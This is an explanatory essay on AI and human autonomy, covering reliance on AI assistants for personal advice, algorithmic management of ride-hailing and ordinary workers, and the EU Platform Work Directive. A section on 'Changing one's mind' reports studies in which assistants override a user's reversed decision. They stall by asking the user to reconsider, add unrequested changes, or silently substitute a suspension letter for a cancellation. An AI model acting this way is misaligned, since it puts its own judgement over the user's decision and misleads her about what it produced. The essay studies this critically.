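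Shaw and Nave cite evidence that doctors' unaided diagnoses got worse after repeated use of AI. Whether the same happens to judgement about friendships or careers is unknown, because none of these studies took an assistant away from people who had relied on it for months. Some users in *Who's in Charge?* seemed unable to manage without an assistant. They asked whether to shower or eat first, or worried about running out of messages. But many were already in serious difficulty, and transcripts can't show whether relying on the assistant had made them less capable or they relied on it because they were struggling.

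A better test would recruit people who regularly ask an AI for personal advice and pay a random half of them to stop for two months. If the people who stopped found decisions hard at first but soon coped as well as before, they had probably just been out of practice. The experiment would also show whether they wanted the assistant back.

### Changing one's mind

Even if Ines can still decide for herself, her assistant may not carry out her decision, because it also keeps a record of what she used to want. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied cases in which an assistant overrides a user's current instruction, without her permission, based on the picture of her it has accumulated.

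Yang had six models each hold long conversations with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. The executive then reversed that decision and asked for a message, such as an email offering Alex the job back. The models supplied a usable message in 197 of 270 attempts. GPT-5.5 did so all 45 times, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only four times because it usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. When Yang asked five of the models for the same messages with no earlier conversation, they wrote them every time. Of the 197 messages, 71 contained changes that the executive hadn't requested, such as added apologies.

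Yang then tested how people respond, using 360 Americans and an assistant with scripted replies. In an imaginary scenario, participants invested in a start-up and worked with the assistant on a letter promoting it. They later chose to withdraw completely, and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling the investment. What it did next varied at random:

| The assistant's response | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter | Sent nothing |
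|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing this out | 12% | 75% | 13% |
| Asked whether they wanted to hear its view first | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| Openly resisted, citing the earlier conversation | 60% | 0% | 40% |

Of the 60 people who got the suspension letter, 45 sent it, and 11 of those said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. These 11 had acted against their own stated decision even though the full text was on the screen. People in this group felt no more pressure to change their minds than those whose assistant did what they asked.

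The other 34 said that they now wanted to suspend the investment. The letter may not be the reason, because 43% of the people whose assistant obeyed also ended up preferring suspension. Many participants were evidently not very committed to a decision about imaginary money. They also couldn't edit the letter themselves and had to ask the assistant for changes. The assistant passed off one letter as another, which is closer to deception than to the honest help that Ines gets.

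### Would people accept a more careful assistant?

Asking permission before giving advice seems more respectful, and 37 of the 61 people whose assistant did so chose to hear its view. Every letter they sent carried out the cancellation they had asked for, but far fewer of them sent one than when the assistant just did as they asked. The question may have served some of them well if it led them to think again, but if it merely put them off, it obstructed a decision they had already made. Yang recommends saving such questions for high-stakes decisions. Yang also recommends that assistants point out any substantial change separately from the letter and get the user's approval, but the experiment didn't test this.

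Cheng and colleagues suggest that disclaimers, or teaching people about flattery, might make users like flattering assistants less. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that assistants could check in from time to time, as people do with each other. Neither paper tested its suggestion.

Most of the evidence about what users prefer comes from ratings they gave during or just after a conversation, before they knew how the advice turned out. A company could ask again a month later, after users had acted on the advice, for example by sending a message or apologizing. If users then preferred an assistant that had disagreed with them to one that had flattered them, the company would have a commercial reason to offer that assistant. If they still preferred the flattering one, it would be harder to argue that they didn't know what they were choosing.

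## What happens to workers' choices when software assigns the work?

Ines can ignore her assistant's advice without losing any money. Her flatmate Tom has more at stake, because he drives for a ride-hailing app in the evenings and software decides which trips to offer him. Algorithmic management means using software to assign, price, monitor or evaluate work. On a ride or delivery platform it works roughly like this:

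1. The program forecasts demand from past trips, the time of day, the weather and local events. It may raise prices where it expects too few drivers.
2. When a passenger asks for a ride, the program picks a driver. Tom's phone shows him the pick-up point, a price of £6 and a 12-second countdown.
3. The program records whether he accepts, declines or lets the time run out. If he takes the trip, it also records his route and the passenger's rating.
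4. These records can affect which trips it offers him next, what bonuses he gets and whether his account stays open.

Platforms differ in the details, and drivers often don't know them. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* describes sanctions in online platform work that range from withholding better-paid assignments to deactivation, or shutting workers out of their accounts.

### The freedom to refuse

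On paper, Tom has more freedom than most employees:

| Decision | What Tom may do | What can narrow his choice |
|---|---|---|
| When to work | Log on and off as he likes | His bills, and bonuses for busy hours |
| Which trips to take | Decline any offer | The countdown, and not knowing whether refusals count against him |
| How to treat passengers | Chat or stay silent | Ratings |
| What to charge | Take the price or leave it | The company sets it |
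| Which rules to work under | Switch to another platform | He may have to start again without his ratings |

A driver's belief in a hidden rule can influence him even if the rule doesn't exist. Suppose a £6 trip would cost Tom £8, counting petrol and the value he puts on his time, so declining it would save him £2. But other drivers have told him that refusals count against them, and he guesses that each one brings a 1 in 200 chance of losing £800 worth of work. That is an expected loss of £4, so he accepts. The company hasn't threatened him or told him anything false. If it announced that refusals had no consequences, and he believed it, he would turn the trip down.

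A low price isn't coercion by itself, since a driver who declines is no worse off than before the offer. It gets close to coercion when the company penalises refusals and the driver can't bear the penalty. Tom, a driver with a day job, could live without the app. A driver with a leased car and no other income may find losing her account unacceptable. The same message can therefore put far more pressure on her than on him.

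Some workers seem to be in her position. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries, in which drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. In a survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer such surveys, so the true rate could be lower.

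In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's software had unlawfully penalized riders who missed work by cutting their access to later shifts, even if they had been ill or on strike.

But low pay can restrict workers' choices even when there is no penalty for refusing a job. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. More than half had gone a whole day without a proper meal in the past year because they couldn't afford one. A courier who can't afford to eat may take every job even if the company never punishes refusals. On Raz's account, she lacks an adequate range of options whether or not anyone has coerced her.

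### Consent through small choices

Many ride-hailing drivers nevertheless say they enjoy working under an algorithm and find choice in it. *The Making of the Good Bad Job* (Cameron, 2024) draws on a seven-year qualitative study to explain why. Earlier research had mostly predicted that surveillance and standardised tasks would make for bad jobs.

Cameron divides drivers' tactics into engagement tactics, in which they generally follow the app's nudges, and deviance tactics, in which they manipulate their input to the system. A driver might, for example, log off until prices rise. Cameron finds that both sets of tactics produce consent, meaning active and enthusiastic effort that serves the company's interests. Drivers come to see themselves as skilful whether they follow the nudges or get around them. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Cameron describes each interaction with the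 app as producing this consent.

*Making out While Driving*, an earlier study by Cameron, found that drivers turn the work into games. According to Knowledge at Wharton, those who play the "relational game" try to give passengers a good ride, follow their ratings closely and get on well with the app. One driver handed out water and snacks after a football match. Those who play the "efficiency game" try to earn the most in the least time and say little to passengers. The app doesn't let them track their efforts accurately, so they build their own tracking tools, and some come to treat the app as an opponent.

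A driver may make a hundred decisions a week about which trips to take and where to wait, but have no say over the prices or the rules. Cameron calls this a "good bad job" and argues that making so many choices can distract drivers from the job's structural problems.

Drivers may still be right to like it. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2019) estimated that Uber drivers gained more than twice as much from the work as they would have under less flexible arrangements, where the gain is any pay above the least they would have accepted for those hours. Some of the researchers had worked for Uber, but the result is plausible for someone like Tom, who can stop whenever a friend calls. However, the result concerns the freedom to choose one's hours, and drivers could value that highly and still object to how the company treats them once they have logged on.

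Drivers who outwit the app are harder to interpret. Those who work out when prices rise gain some control over their income. Cameron counts this as consent, along with following the app's nudges, but only when the driver is enthusiastic, so the theory can still be wrong about some drivers. A driver who resents every trip and takes it to pay the rent is under pressure, and her compliance isn't consent in this sense. Cameron and Human Rights Watch may therefore both be right, about different drivers or about the same driver in better and worse months.

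To game the rules, drivers must also be able to learn them. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023), an ethnographic study of ride-hailing pay that varies with data about the work, found that drivers described it as a form of gambling. If Tom earns £9 for one 20-minute trip and £6.50 for a similar one the next day, he can't tell whether the difference reflects demand, his record or chance, so he can make many choices without learning which ones earn him more.

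### Software in ordinary workplaces

Employers outside the gig economy also use software to manage people. The AIM-WORK survey, described in Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*, covered 70,316 people across all EU states in 2024 and 2025. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), software automatically allocates working time for 24% of EU workers and tasks for 21%. In Poland, it assigns tasks to 40% of workers. Only 2% of EU workers are subject to strong forms of both digital monitoring and algorithmic management.

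An OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, published in 2025, gives much higher figures. In the United States, 90% of firms had adopted at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The survey covers 15 kinds of tool, including software that records working time, and many of them don't use AI. A firm counts as an adopter even if the tool affects only a few of its staff. The European survey is therefore a better guide to how many people have software directing their work.

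Two studies have used the AIM-WORK data to examine how much discretion these workers have. Mariscal De Gante Martin and Villani (2026), in *Algorithmic management and working conditions in Europe*, found that people under algorithmic management reported less autonomy, less ability to take breaks and more stress. The link was strongest where software controlled how people did their tasks and how fast they worked, and people exposed to several practices tended to fare worse. But a survey taken at one time can't show whether the software caused these differences, because employers may find it easiest to automate the management of jobs that already left little room for judgement.

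The other study, *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), found the harmful associations almost exclusively in Central and Eastern European member states. In Western member states, the results for job quality were generally neutral, which the study attributes to labour market institutions that prevented the harm. The mix of jobs could also explain some of the contrast, but if software reduced discretion wherever employers installed it, the reduction should appear in Western states too. The contrast gives some support to Jedlička's complaint that theories of gradual disempowerment leave out how people and institutions respond.

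About 60% of the managers in the OECD survey said the tools had improved their decisions, partly by giving them more information and autonomy. Yet 27% said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable when one was wrong. Managers who cannot follow the software's logic may be unable to judge a decision even when they have full authority over it.

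### Approving what the software has ranked

The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece by a company executive, describes a recruiter who reviews a shortlist drawn up by AI. She makes the final decision, but the software has already determined whom she considers. If it cuts 250 applicants to six, she may never learn that she would have preferred one of the other 244.

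In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) give a philosophical account of the autonomy that professionals can lose in this way. This is autonomy within a field of skill, which a person can lose while still running the rest of her life as well as before. It requires authenticity, as in Prunkl's account, and skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgements in the field.

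The first threat to competence is that AI systems rarely give clear signs of failure. A cracked shovel looks broken, and a radiologist can see when a patient in an MRI scanner has stopped holding their breath and pause the scan. But an AI system's wrong answer usually looks much like a right one, so users don't know when to stop relying on it and think for themselves.

A general accuracy score doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a doctor receives 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and has time to check 100. If she picks those at random, she will come across about five of the errors. If the system could flag 100 unusual cases that included 30 of the errors, she could find up to 30 by checking those instead. The recommendations are equally accurate either way, but the flags would give her much more control over what happens to her patients.

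Competence can also fade with disuse. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which auditors who had worked mainly with decision-support software were less able to perform audit tasks than others with similar experience. They don't consider every such loss a problem, since a programmer who gets worse at writing code alone may still achieve more of what she wants with an AI system's help. They worry more about people losing control over their own values and the ability to make decisions.

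On authenticity, they argue that a person can judge whether a change in her values suits her only if she can become aware of it. If an AI system's assumptions gradually become hers without her noticing, she never gets to accept or reject them. They consider this harder to notice and repair than a lost skill.

The evidence for this part is weaker. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who classified medical images with a biased AI system kept making the same kinds of errors as the system after researchers took it away. This shows that a bias can outlast the system, but misreading an image is a mistake, not a change of values. They also cite Jakesch and colleagues' experiment with slanted writing assistants. Neither experiment tested their hypothesis that inauthentic values build up slowly over years.

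An institution can also punish professionals for disagreeing with the software. NarxCare, a system used in the United States, predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted. It screens the patient's record of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. A doctor who knows about the pet might want to prescribe anyway. But doctors who prescribe more than the system advises can be labelled overprescribers, and risk losing their licences or being prosecuted. Their freedom to overrule it is like that of a driver who may decline any trip but fears losing her account if she does.

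### Checking the machine or doing the work

Buijsman and colleagues report that popular techniques for explaining AI outputs haven't helped people accept right answers or reject wrong ones more often. They suggest warnings instead, for instance when a case differs greatly from the data the system learned from, but concede that this still needs testing.

Their more ambitious proposal is to stop using people mainly to correct machines. Attention drifts when errors are rare, and someone who only checks gets less practice at the task. In a breast cancer screening study they cite, a radiologist and an AI system replaced the usual two radiologists. Each examined the scans independently, and either could flag a possible cancer. This saved work and improved detection, and the radiologist kept practising the skill because she still read every scan.

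Workers at many companies may be spending more of their time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an April 2026 report by an MIT working group that studied more than 20 companies in four industry groups and found this shift in the AI applications it examined. The report found no consistent pattern in how the applications changed the skills people needed, so it doesn't show that supervisors lose skills. The same article describes a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, who argue that people may pay less attention when an AI agent keeps asking them to approve its actions, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it.

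Supervising machines doesn't necessarily reduce a worker's autonomy. An operator who now watches six machines may have more interesting decisions to make. That depends partly on whether she has the time and knowledge to notice a mistake, and whether her employer will approve if she stops the line.

### The Platform Work Directive

European Union law now tries to secure some of those conditions for people who work through apps, of whom there are about 43 million in the EU. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, starts with their employment status. Where the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Its main rules on software are:

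- **Transparency:** Platforms must tell people which automated systems they use, the main factors behind the decisions and how much each factor counts. This includes how a person's own behaviour affects those decisions.
- **Limits on data:** Automated systems may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, collect data on them when they aren't working or offering to work, or predict whether they will exercise rights such as joining a union.
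- **Human oversight:** Platforms must evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives. The staff responsible must have the training and authority to overrule the software, and protection from dismissal for doing so. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account.
- **Review:** Workers can ask for an explanation of any automated decision. For serious ones, such as a suspension, they must get written reasons by the day it takes effect, and an answer within two weeks if they ask for a review.

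If Tom drove in Milan, these rules could let him find out whether refusing trips counts against him. If it doesn't, he can decline the £6 trip without worrying, but if it does, he may still have to accept, even though he will know the penalty. The transparency rules require platforms to disclose such a penalty but don't themselves forbid it. A separate rule bans using automated systems to put "undue pressure" on workers, but it protects only those who count as employees, which is one reason the presumption of employment matters.

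The directive also lets workers take their ratings to another platform. If the new platform gives those ratings any weight, this could make it easier for drivers to leave, and so reduce what Pettit would call the old platform's domination of them.

Requiring a human to decide on suspensions may achieve little if that person only approves what the software proposes. An employee deciding 300 cases in an eight-hour day would have 96 seconds for each. The directive requires "sufficient human resources" for oversight but sets no minimum time per case. Its protection for staff who overrule the software is probably more useful, because it addresses the problem doctors face with NarxCare.

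Only four member states wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, while Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into effect. Germany had published no draft text by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). On the day of the deadline, a Commission vice-president urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new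 directive* (2026).

Until a country passes its own law, drivers there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, though they may have other protection. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in August 2026, more than three months before the deadline, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

The directive also applies only to digital labour platforms. The Joint Research Centre argues that the policy debate should extend to people in regular jobs whose employers manage them in similar ways. A warehouse worker whose employer's software sets her pace gets no rights from the directive, even in the four countries that met the deadline.
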